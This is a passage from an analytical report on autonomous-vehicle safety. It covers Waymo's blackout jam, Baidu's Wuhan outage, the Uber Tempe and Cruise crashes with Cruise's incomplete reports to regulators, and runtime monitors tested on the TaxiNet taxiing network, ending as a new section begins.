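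In the model, the average number of stopped cars depends little on whether requests arrive at random or in bunches, or on whether staff answer the newest or the oldest first. Four other assumptions matter a great deal.

In the model, a car waits for confirmation however long that takes. If it instead stopped waiting after two minutes and treated the junction as an ordinary four-way stop, it would stand for at most two minutes in every 22, and no more than about 73 cars would stand at once. But cars would sometimes cross without the confirmation they had requested. Observers quoted by the Taxi Workers Alliance described Waymo cars running through dark junctions on the evening of the blackout, so this risk deserves some weight.

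Staff also work at a constant speed in the model. If bad connections halved that speed to 600 requests an hour, 200 cars would be stopped even at the normal rate of requests, and 600 cars at the higher rate.

The fleet has a fixed size too, though a company can withdraw cars. If it parked half of them out of the way, the remaining 400 could keep moving.

The last assumption, that standing cars don't cause further requests, is the most doubtful. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose that every hundred standing cars cause each moving car to make one extra request an hour. Staff can keep up only when

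(3 + S/100) × (800 − S) = 1,200,

which gives S ≈ 677. When the power returns, the 3 becomes a 1, and the equation has two solutions, at about 63 and 637 cars. With fewer than 63 cars standing, the queue clears. With more, it grows or shrinks towards 637 and stays there. The jam would therefore outlast the blackout, in conditions the same fleet handles easily on any other day, until staff worked much faster or someone removed cars. Nobody has shown that this happened in San Francisco, but a company that plans only for the first surge could be caught out by it.

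### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer said the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

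One of those passengers, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. He told Wang (2026) that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took almost two hours, and that nobody answered when he tried to reach customer service. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also mentions videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

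Little else is certain. The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary judgement and said the investigation was continuing. After about half an hour, a recorded message in Lu's car gave the cause as a "network issue", and a customer-service agent told another passenger much the same. These explanations to customers fall well short of an engineering finding. In early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Wuhan's transport bureau had said in April that it would publish the results of its investigation.

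The press has speculated about the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost their link to Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in the driving software. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest that a problem with cloud communication or the algorithms triggered a safe stop that Baidu had not designed for a mass failure. By August, some reports, including 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), were stating a cloud failure as fact.

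Zhu's explanation is plausible. So many cars stopping in one evening is strong evidence of a shared cause, but a failed server, a broken data link or a faulty release could each have caused the stoppage. No one has published how many cars were on the road, so the fault may have affected the whole fleet or only part of it.

The Chinese government reacted more broadly than regulators in California had. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a halt to new permits for driverless vehicles that kept companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to another city. Three agencies also asked local governments to review their own safety and improve monitoring. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage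 Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg's sources said in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) that permits gradually resumed in some cities after an industry review ended in late June.

Apollo Go returned to parts of outer Wuhan in August. That month, a computer-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026), linked the outage to a proposed law that would set specific requirements for autonomous vehicles and their makers.

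The pause covered companies whose cars had not failed. That is hard on them, but it makes some sense if the concern is a weakness that any large fleet could have. Without a published cause, though, Baidu's competitors can't check whether their own fleets have it.

### Why a safe stop can be unsafe for a city

Two hypothetical cities each have 1,000 robotaxis, and in both the average car stops in its lane once every 1,000 hours. In the first city the stops are independent, so about one car stops every hour, and the chance of ten or more stopping in the same hour is about one in nine million. In the second, cars stop only when a central server fails, which happens once every 1,000 hours, so no cars stop for roughly six weeks and then all 1,000 stop together.

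Each car has the same failure rate in both cities, so no test of one car, however long, can distinguish the cities.

The harm also grows faster than the number of cars. When one car stands in a lane, others drive round it. Suppose that a city has 2,000 blocks with two lanes in each, and that an ambulance can get through unless both lanes of a block are occupied. If 4 cars stop in randomly chosen lanes, the expected number of fully blocked blocks is

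2,000 × (4/4,000) × (3/3,999) ≈ 0.0015.

If 400 cars stop, it is

2,000 × (400/4,000) × (399/3,999) ≈ 20.

A hundred times as many stopped cars block about 13,000 times as many streets. Real cars would cause more blockages than randomly placed ones, because they stop where the traffic is. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that he expected Waymo's cars to cluster at the busiest junctions, and many of the complaints did concern main roads.

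A designer considering a single car compares the risk of driving on with the risk of stopping. If the car has lost a sensor or doesn't understand a junction, stopping usually looks safer, though a later section describes a robotaxi that did serious harm by pulling over after a crash. The comparison leaves out the people stuck behind the car, and leaving them out is tolerable only while stops are rare and scattered.

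Where the car stops matters too. Zhu argues that the Wuhan cars should have been able to pull over. Lu said his car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, which suggests that it could still drive but needed authorization to move.

Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Under it, a level 4 car must deal with its own failures, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live lane until a remote assistant answers, in a way that a human driver would not. A firm minimum would help with the Wuhan failure if Zhu is right about its cause, but it would help less on a gridlocked street with nowhere to pull over.

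### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

Waymo made two main technical changes after the blackout. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights. Waymo also told the city's supervisors in March that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

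Marking a region is a good fix for a blackout because one message replaces hundreds of requests, and staff do not have to confirm the same dark junction for each car. But it creates a new common cause of failure, since a mistaken message would reach every car in the region. More seriously, it removes only requests about dark signals. An earthquake would bring rubble, broken water mains and police in unusual places, each of which could prompt more requests.

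On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people visited San Francisco for the Independence Day fireworks, and Waymo's cars again helped to jam the streets. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), one resident describes being stuck behind six of them. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed". These overrides, the last means of clearing a street, let a police officer or firefighter take control of a car and move it by hand.

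Neither Waymo nor the city has published a technical cause, so it is unclear whether remote assistance was overloaded again. The city's transport agency also had failures that night, and apologised for bus queues half a mile long. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies.

Unlike a substation fire, the fireworks were scheduled. Some residents want robotaxis kept away from such events, which would be the same kind of containment Waymo used on freeways. Smith accepts this as a short-term measure but objects to making it permanent, because a cleaner still has to get home at night and a hospital technician has to get to work.

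### Extra staff, drills and rules

The obvious remedy for an overloaded queue is more staff. In the model above, keeping all 800 cars moving during the blackout would take 40 answers a minute, twice the original capacity. On a normal day, staff would be busy only a third of the time. That is expensive, but fire brigades are also paid to be on standby. Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

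Extra staff cannot help if the network is down, and an emergency may multiply requests by ten instead of three. Designing cars to need help less often is therefore better protection than adding staff. Staff are still needed to handle unforeseen surges and to find a car that is blocking an ambulance.

A company can test most of this without blocking a street. It can replay recorded requests to its real remote staff at three times the usual rate while a simulated fleet waits for their answers. Raising the rate until the queue stops clearing would show how many cars the staff can support. Engineers can look for failures like Wuhan's by listing everything the cars share, such as servers, mobile networks, map updates and the current release, and cutting off each in turn in simulation. Tests with a few real cars on a closed course would then show where a car stops when it loses that service. Engineers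 could also divide the fleet between separate servers, so that one failure stops only some of the cars. These tests cover only the shared parts that someone has listed, but there are far fewer shared parts to list than traffic situations.

Emergency drills test the people involved. Philip Koopman, who criticized Waymo's quick fixes, told Axios that the company should hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Two months before the blackout, law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-author had proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to join simulated emergencies. San Francisco asks companies to prepare emergency plans and rehearse them with its agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then, if the city requests it, on the road.

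A table-top exercise could easily have found the hotline's weakness. Someone playing a dispatcher would only have to ask who answers when thirty calls come in during one evening. A road exercise can test whether firefighters can move a car by hand, but it would probably miss the queue because thirty cars wouldn't overload staff who can support hundreds.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new Texas regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, after robotaxis there blocked first responders. Compulsory plans are better than voluntary ones, but the San Francisco blackout suggests that a plan alone won't do much. Waymo already had a hotline for emergency services and had trained more than 25,000 first responders, yet a dispatcher still spent 53 minutes on the phone. Regulators should ask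 for load test results along with the plan.

The required evidence should also grow with the fleet. Cummings and Koopman both favour extra permit conditions above a certain number of cars, and San Francisco wants requirements in proportion to fleet size. The queue model supports these proposals, since a fleet of 400 cars could cope with a blackout that would immobilise half of a fleet of 800. The Taxi Workers Alliance would go further and cap the number of cars for the foreseeable future. A fixed cap would be simpler to enforce, but it would give companies no reason to make their cars less dependent on remote staff.

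Waymo told the commission in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rule-making. It argued that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. Both points are about how a car handles a dark signal, but the city was asking what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once. The jam on the Fourth of July, five months later, made that question harder to dismiss.

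## When the company is part of the failure: Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

During the San Francisco blackout, the number of remote staff and a jammed telephone line mattered as much as Waymo's software. Company decisions mattered even more in two earlier crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after Uber had weakened several safeguards one at a time. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise then lost its permit, partly because its account of the crash was incomplete.

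### Tempe in seconds

The Tempe car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. On the evening of 18 March, it was driving a test route at about 45 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat ready to take over. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

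| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
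| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The sensors first detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. The problem was how it predicted her path. It based the prediction on her earlier positions and the usual goal of whatever kind of object it had classified her as. Whenever it changed that classification, it discarded her earlier positions and started again as if she were a new object.

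Suppose a woman is crossing a road at 4.5 feet per second. The software can use two seconds of measurements to predict that she will be nine feet farther across in another two seconds. Without those measurements, it has only her current position, so it treats her as standing still.

Keeping the tracking history would not have been enough. Even when the label stayed the same long enough to build up a track, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian, and it never recognised the woman the car hit as one. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

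### The delayed brakes

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The first limit was about three quarters of what the brakes could achieve on that road. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency before braking, because engineers feared that false alarms would make it brake hard unnecessarily. They had some reason to worry about sudden stops, since other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in eighteen months.

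The operator was meant to use that second to take control, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

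The car covered about 22 metres in those last 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that, without the delay, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the brakes weak for most of that distance. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. An engineer who tested only removing the delay might have decided it was hardly worth the extra false alarms.

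The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it drove the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test in Britain with a dummy, the same model of car also avoided the collision or slowed sharply.

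Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The large difference in outcome therefore came mostly from what each system did next.

### Decisions that were dangerous together

Until autumn 2017 each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cruise and others still used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

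The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to react. It names her inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's weak safety management, Herzberg's own crossing and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing factors.

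People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as it improves. Researchers call this automation complacency. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the work of a safety manager.

| Decision | What could make it tolerable | What made it dangerous |
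|---|---|---|
| Discard earlier positions when a label changes | Prompt hard braking after a late prediction | The one-second delay |
| Wait a second before braking hard | A warned, attentive operator | No alert at the start of the delay |
| Switch off Volvo's emergency braking | An equally capable replacement | Uber's refusal to brake hard merely to soften a crash |
| Use one operator instead of two | Regular checks of the recordings | Supervisors who rarely watched them |

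The NTSB draws the last two connections itself. It accepts that a brief delay before braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objects to what Uber combined with the delay. The failures came from interactions among decisions as well as among components, and nobody at Uber had the full-time job of considering them together.

Nine months later, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It had removed the delay, brought back the second operator and changed the software to keep an object's history. It had also moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command took priority, so the conflict that had justified switching off Volvo's system could be solved. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

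### San Francisco: the first collision

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of its crash in one filing to California's utilities commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car was crossing a junction at 17.6 mph. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had entered the crosswalk against the signal. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds, and she landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when braking could have prevented the second collision. The Cruise car began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

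Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it still counts the software's lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. The software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and compared them with the car's own, but it had not accounted for the possibility that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide.

### A safe stop with someone under the car

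The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. It then started moving again with her underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car was pulling over, a form of safe stop. Its software was no longer tracking the woman's position correctly, so it placed the impact on the side of the car. The car should have made an emergency stop, but because the software had registered a side impact, it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, and the software did not accept the car's position as a place to stop.

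The car would not have tried to pull over if it had diagnosed the impact correctly, and even after that mistake, with a correct map the pull-over would apparently have ended where it began. Neither mistake alone would have been enough to drag her, so this was another interaction failure. The software needed to locate her. Better recognition of pedestrians would have made no difference at this stage, because Cruise's software responded in the same way to a collision with any object that was not a vehicle.

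One of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues it was good that this had happened after 20 feet, since the cars were programmed to search for a stopping place for up to 100 feet or a full block.

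After a collision, a car has to weigh the harm of blocking a lane against the harm of moving. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, and suppose that dragging a person is H times as bad as blocking the lane. Moving makes sense only if

p × H < 1, so p < 1/H.

If H is 1,000, the probability that nobody is there must be above 99.9 per cent. It could not be that high for a car that had been tracking a pedestrian in the next lane three seconds earlier and had just hit something.

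After a glancing blow on a fast road, or beside a burning vehicle, staying put may be more dangerous than moving, and fleets that stop in the lane can block a city's streets. Engineers usually test whether a car can reach a safe stop when something goes wrong, but they also need to test whether it starts moving towards one when it should stay still, including when it has false information about what it has hit. A tester could place a dummy under a stationary car, feed the software a false report of a side impact and check that the wheels do not turn.

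### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineering director wrote to the 77 employees in the company's emergency chat channel that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman underneath it. More than a hundred people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed. Before the meeting with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly".

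Cruise's plan was to show officials a 45-second video and answer their questions. Nobody planned to point out the dragging.

| Authority | First briefing on 3 October | When it received a clear record of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m.; the video failed and the presenter paused it at the impact | 1:40 p.m., when Cruise sent the full video |
| California DMV | 11:30 a.m.; the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October, when Cruise uploaded the full video |
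| California utilities commission | About 12:30 p.m., by telephone; no video | 19 October, when Cruise sent the full video |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m.; the video played properly | During the meeting |

At the city meeting, officials noticed that the car had moved, asked whether the woman was underneath and were told truthfully that she was. This was the most important fact about the crash, and whether an agency learned it on 3 October depended largely on a presenter's home internet connection.

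Cruise's senior leaders knew about the dragging by about 7 a.m., but its press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They wanted to correct early stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision and did not mention the Nissan. That correction was fair, but the company came to focus on almost nothing else.

Cruise's one-day written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although the agency's rules required a description of events before, during and after a crash. For the ten-day report, a paralegal asked colleagues for any updates and, in particular, any news of the pedestrian. Someone replied that there was none, meaning no news of her medical condition, but the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise first reported in writing that the car had pulled her forward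 in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for the disclosure.

Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and finds that the evidence does not establish an intent to mislead. The firm had access to more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff, but it interviewed no regulators. Cruise and General Motors were its clients.

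### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the car's behaviour and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Within three days Cruise had stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still.

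The utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized. Cruise offered $75,000, while Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. In June 2024 the utilities commission approved a settlement of $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty that September over the incomplete crash reports. In November Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission reflects worse on the company than Quinn Emanuel's finding does. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

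These sums are small for a carmaker. The suspension did far more damage, and Cruise might have avoided at least one of the two grounds for it by adding one sentence to what it said on 3 October.

### Can anyone test how a company will respond?

Some company behaviour happens every day and can be tested as effectively as any component. One example is whether Uber's operators obeyed its rule against using phones. If one operator in ten broke the rule on a typical trip, a supervisor who watched 30 randomly chosen recordings would have had a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one violation. Uber had the recordings, and in under a year it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule, but it usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation.

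An auditor could sample crash reports in the same way, picking twenty minor crashes a year and comparing the company's report of each with what the car recorded. Minor crashes are common enough to provide a useful sample, and a company that leaves embarrassing facts out of those reports will probably do the same after a serious crash.

Serious crashes are too rare for this, so a company has to rehearse. Even if the exercises were independent and realistic, ten successes would still leave a 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the probability of failure. In practice, the exercises would be neither independent nor realistic. Staff behave better when they know someone is assessing them, and a drill cannot reproduce the pressure of a real news story. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and the DMV's director was due at its offices that day to discuss the expansion.

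Exercises are much better at finding faults that would occur every time. Cruise had a written plan for its most serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it because it took too much manual work. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had processed all the car's other data. A single drill could have exposed both problems. A more demanding drill would introduce an embarrassing fact a few hours after the company's first statement and measure how long the company took to tell each regulator.

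The authority to halt operations also needs to be tested. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise says it was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Those miles provided almost no evidence of what a car would do with a person underneath it, and in the one known case the car had dragged the pedestrian.

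After Tempe, Uber let any employee request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. That is useful, but executives with a service to protect still make the decision. A stronger arrangement would give a named safety officer the power to stop the fleet without the executives' consent, and require the executives to justify restarting it. A company could rehearse this by having the officer give the order without warning and timing how long the cars take to park out of traffic lanes.

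Disclosure rules can remove some of the discretion that Cruise used badly. Cruise concluded that it did not have to send the DMV a written report of the crash, because that requirement applied to cars on a testing permit and this car was operating under a deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, California required less paperwork once a car had moved from testing to commercial service. Regulators should instead set a fixed deadline for companies to submit the complete recording and a description of every movement until the car's final stop. Companies could still break this rule, but they could no longer justify withholding information by saying that nobody had asked for it.

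### Were these ordinary management failures?

A sceptic could reply that these failures had little to do with learned components. An employee watched television at work, her supervisors did not check, and another company gave the public an incomplete account of an accident. Haulage firms and drug companies have done similar things without neural networks. Hopkins argued similarly about Three Mile Island, and the official findings lend the argument support. Even the worst technical choices look like conventional engineering. People decided to discard the track history and delay the brakes, and a mislabelled map is a familiar kind of mistake.

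This is right about Cruise's dealings with regulators. Nobody needed to understand machine learning to give an honest account of the crash, and Cruise's engineers had worked out the essential fact within hours.

It is less convincing for Tempe. The changing labels came from the perception software, which was presumably learned, and Uber delayed the brakes because it could not trust that software's alarms. The operator was left to cover for each weakness in the software. A haulage firm that ignores phone use also puts people at risk, but unlike the firm's lorries, Uber's car held back its emergency brakes for a second in the expectation that the operator was watching. Checking on the operator was therefore part of the car's braking system.

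## Monitoring a learned component in operation: the TaxiNet experiments

Uber's test car in Tempe depended on its operator to notice when the software was wrong. Runtime monitors automate that job. Engineers have tried many of them on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images. Boeing developed it for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Nobody intends to put it into service, and researchers have published its failures in much more detail than robotaxi companies publish their own.

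### From a wing camera to the steering

A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan points forward. From each image, the network estimates two numbers. The cross-track error is the plane's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline in degrees. The network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), but the controller behind it is a single hand-written formula. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for checking neural networks, gives it as

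steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error.

If the plane is 5 metres to one side of the line and points 10 degrees away from it, the formula gives a steering angle of −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which turns the plane back towards the line. The steering returns to zero once the plane is angled towards the line by about 1.7 degrees for every metre between them. The plane rolls on at 5 metres per second, the camera takes another image, and the loop repeats.

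The control loop determines which errors matter. If the network's estimate is always wrong by 2 metres in the same direction, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the plane then taxis smoothly along a line 2 metres from the centre. Errors that change direction from one image to the next partly cancel out, but can still do harm. In the *SAVER* experiment, with random noise on every pixel, a plane starting 5 metres off the centreline had less than a 90 per cent chance of being within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres.

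### What light, shadows and markings did

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran TaxiNet in X-Plane, a flight simulator that also generates the camera images. Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Each 30-second run began at a random time of day, in random weather, with the plane up to 8 metres from the line and up to 30 degrees off its direction. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in ten seconds and then stay there.

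In over 4,000 runs, the plane met this requirement 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed cases with the true position instead of the network's estimates, the controller passed every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts its markings. The afternoon failures were harder to explain. TaxiNet worked very well at noon under a clear sky, and at 2 p.m. it did much better under dark cloud than in sunshine. The researchers noticed that on clear afternoons the plane's shadow moved across the image. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This was an interaction failure, because the shadow came into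 view only when there was both afternoon sun and a clear sky.

Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82 per cent. A new training set with extra images of the intersection raised it to 86 per cent, although the plane then tracked the line less well on the rest of the runway. Another attempt backfired, as Waymo's new prediction method had. When the researchers added intersection images to the existing training set, the success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

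In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) calculated the starting positions from which TaxiNet would steer the plane off the runway within ten seconds. From one such position in the morning, the network mistook a brightly lit marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. At night the marking was too dark to see, and a plane starting from the same position stayed on the runway. From another position, the plane left the runway at night, when darkness hid the centreline, but not in the morning.

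Overcast skies made little difference in this study, apparently because the software averages and shrinks each image before the network receives it. This is consistent with the earlier result about shadows, since leaving the runway is a much larger failure than straying 1.5 metres. Both studies show that "daylight" or "good weather" would be a poor test of whether TaxiNet's output is safe to use.

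### Families of runtime monitor

Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. A simple version measures the brightness and colour saturation of each image and raises an alarm if either is outside the range in the training data. Other versions look inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are active together during training and warns when a new pattern appears.

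Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty. Engineers can use the network's own confidence score, although the score can be high even when the output is wrong. They can also train several versions of the network from different random starting points and treat differences between their outputs as a warning. This fails when all the versions learn the same mistake from the same images.

Monitors can also compare estimates from different sensors. If TaxiNet puts the plane 2 metres left of the centreline and satellite navigation puts it 1 metre right, at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which, so designers often want a third source. It also offers little protection if something disturbs both sensors, as heavy rain can with a camera and a lidar.

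Physical rules are simpler still. A plane moving at 5 metres per second can move sideways by at most 0.2 metres in 0.04 seconds. If the estimated position jumps by 3 metres between two images taken 0.04 seconds apart, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The rule would miss a constant error of 2 metres, because the estimates would change as smoothly as the true position.

Another advantage of simple rules over detectors of unfamiliar inputs is that engineers can measure how much the rules catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a location check. If half of all use outside a car's operating domain happens because the car has left Germany, and the check detects this 99 per cent of the time, it catches 49.5 per cent of all use outside the domain.

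### An unfamiliar image is not a wrong answer

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor needs to find inputs that are out of model scope, meaning that the network gets them wrong. Much research on monitors has concentrated instead on out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble the training data, on the assumption that networks do well on familiar images and badly on others. The two sets overlap but are not identical.

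The researchers' example is a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cats, ships and trucks. It classifies about 94 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. When the researchers brighten the photographs in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80, 55 and then 38 per cent. Nobody can say objectively at which step the photographs become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected all of them at the first step would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

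Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using their knowledge of where each image came from. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the images showed kinds of object the network had no label for, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or altered to fool the network.

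The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses also depends on how common those images are. Suppose a test contains 1,000 ordinary photographs, of which the network gets 63 wrong, and 1,000 photographs of unknown objects, which it must get wrong. The detector catches all the errors on unknown objects, which are 1,000 of the 1,063 errors. In service, only 10 photographs in 1,000 might show unknown objects. The network would then make about 62 errors on the ordinary photographs and 10 on the unknown objects, so the detector would catch only 14 per cent of the errors while still flagging every unknown object.

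It is better to score monitors by the wrong answers they reject, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) does. Guérin and colleagues also found that, among six monitors, those best at detecting unfamiliar images were not reliably the best at detecting errors.

A monitor for TaxiNet needs to detect the errors that endanger the plane, which are not always the largest ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found starting positions where TaxiNet's estimate was badly wrong but the plane recovered, because the controller could cope with the errors along the way. From other positions, small errors added up and took the plane off the runway. The researchers also trained five versions of TaxiNet and checked where their estimates disagreed. In some dangerous positions all five confidently agreed on a wrong estimate, while in some safe positions near the middle of the runway they disagreed.

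### What the TaxiNet monitors caught, and how early

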